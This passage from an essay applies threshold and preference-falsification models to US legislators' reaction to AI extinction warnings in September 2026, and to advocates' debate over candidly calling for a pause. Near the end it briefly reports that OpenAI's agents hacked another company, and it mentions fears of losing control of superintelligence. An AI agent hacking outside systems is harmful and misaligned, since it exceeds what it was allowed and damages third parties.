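However, the other nine could also speak out without public concern. All ten could sign a joint letter on condition that nobody publishes it until everyone has signed. Each would then know that nine others had joined her, which satisfies even the highest threshold. A respected insider or a party leader could also make the subject safe to talk about. Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a call for a slowdown in 2026. Few of them would have attracted attention by speaking alone.

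Public concern could even raise some thresholds. If Republican voters came to see a pause as a Democratic cause, a worried Republican might wait for several others from her own party to speak up first. If legislators are not privately worried, public pressure can only make them pretend to be. Their support would probably disappear when the pressure did, perhaps in the middle of a long negotiation.

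### Congress in September 2026

The members of Congress who spoke up after Coxon's warning look like Granovetter's first group. Coxon posted the warning on 8 September, and several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Within three days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to Solender. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Meta's chief AI officer later also warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, which set off more demands for a pause.

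But legislators who suddenly start talking about a danger may have only just heard of it. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said this was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". If he is right, Coxon mostly persuaded people who had not been worried. Kuran's theory makes it easy to attribute any sudden change of opinion to hidden worry, because worry that nobody could see beforehand seems obvious afterwards.

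Some members may have been hiding doubts instead. The senior Democrat who distrusted extreme predictions also said Coxon was wrong, at a time when many Democrats were repeating his warning. Anonymous surveys of legislators would help show how many hold each view in private. A list experiment, like the one that revealed hidden doubts about the Chinese government, might work with congressional staff.

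Even if the worry was real and long hidden, talking about it did not produce a law before the midterms. Voicing concern can show a president that she has allies, but those allies may still disagree about what to do. The members who spoke up made varied proposals, including a kill switch, a new committee and a ban on superintelligence.

### The dispute over candour

AI safety advocates have argued for years about how much to tell officials. Leahy and Gabe describe a line of reasoning they often heard in 2023, in which someone thinks it would be best to stop developing AGI but considers this impossible. She thinks officials will take her less seriously if she asks for it, so she recommends something milder and avoids saying anything literally false. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because she knows that officials will misunderstand what she believes.

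Leahy and Gabe also think that hiding concern fails as a strategy. People often told them that most of the AI safety community opposed an immediate halt, which made it harder for anyone to ask for one. Those who stayed silent gained influence, but the time left before AGI was running out. Leahy and Gabe claim that many heads of AI companies privately favour a halt as well, but they name none of them, so nobody can check this.

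Several readers objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that a person can want a $20 minimum wage and campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. She is dishonest only if she misrepresents what she prefers. Another worried that if advocates treat silence as concealment, they will accuse people who simply disagree of dishonesty. Someone may oppose a pause because she expects governments to carry it out badly, and she isn't hiding anything when she declines to endorse it.

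Other advocates defend tactical silence because they lose influence when they say they want a pause. Suppose an adviser has publicly backed a pause and now supports a modest bill that makes companies report their safety tests. Opponents can quote her and say the bill is the first step towards giving up America's lead. The bill would be harder to attack if she had asked only for basic transparency. But moderation offers only limited protection. In 2024, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that would not have paused AI development. Opponents still campaigned fiercely against it, and the governor vetoed it.

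In September 2026, blunt warnings of extinction won attention from both parties, which suggests that speaking openly now does less harm than those who argued for silence feared. But OpenAI's agents had recently hacked another company, and the same warnings might have been ignored in 2023.

Granovetter's thresholds support part of Leahy and Gabe's case. Suppose a senator consults ten advisers and only one recommends a pause. If six of the others agree with him but don't say so, she will think he is an outlier, and he may think so too. Any of the six could tell her, "I would prefer a pause, but I think this bill can pass." An adviser who said this only in private would inform the senator without giving opponents a quote, but the other advisers wouldn't hear it and would still be waiting for someone else to speak.
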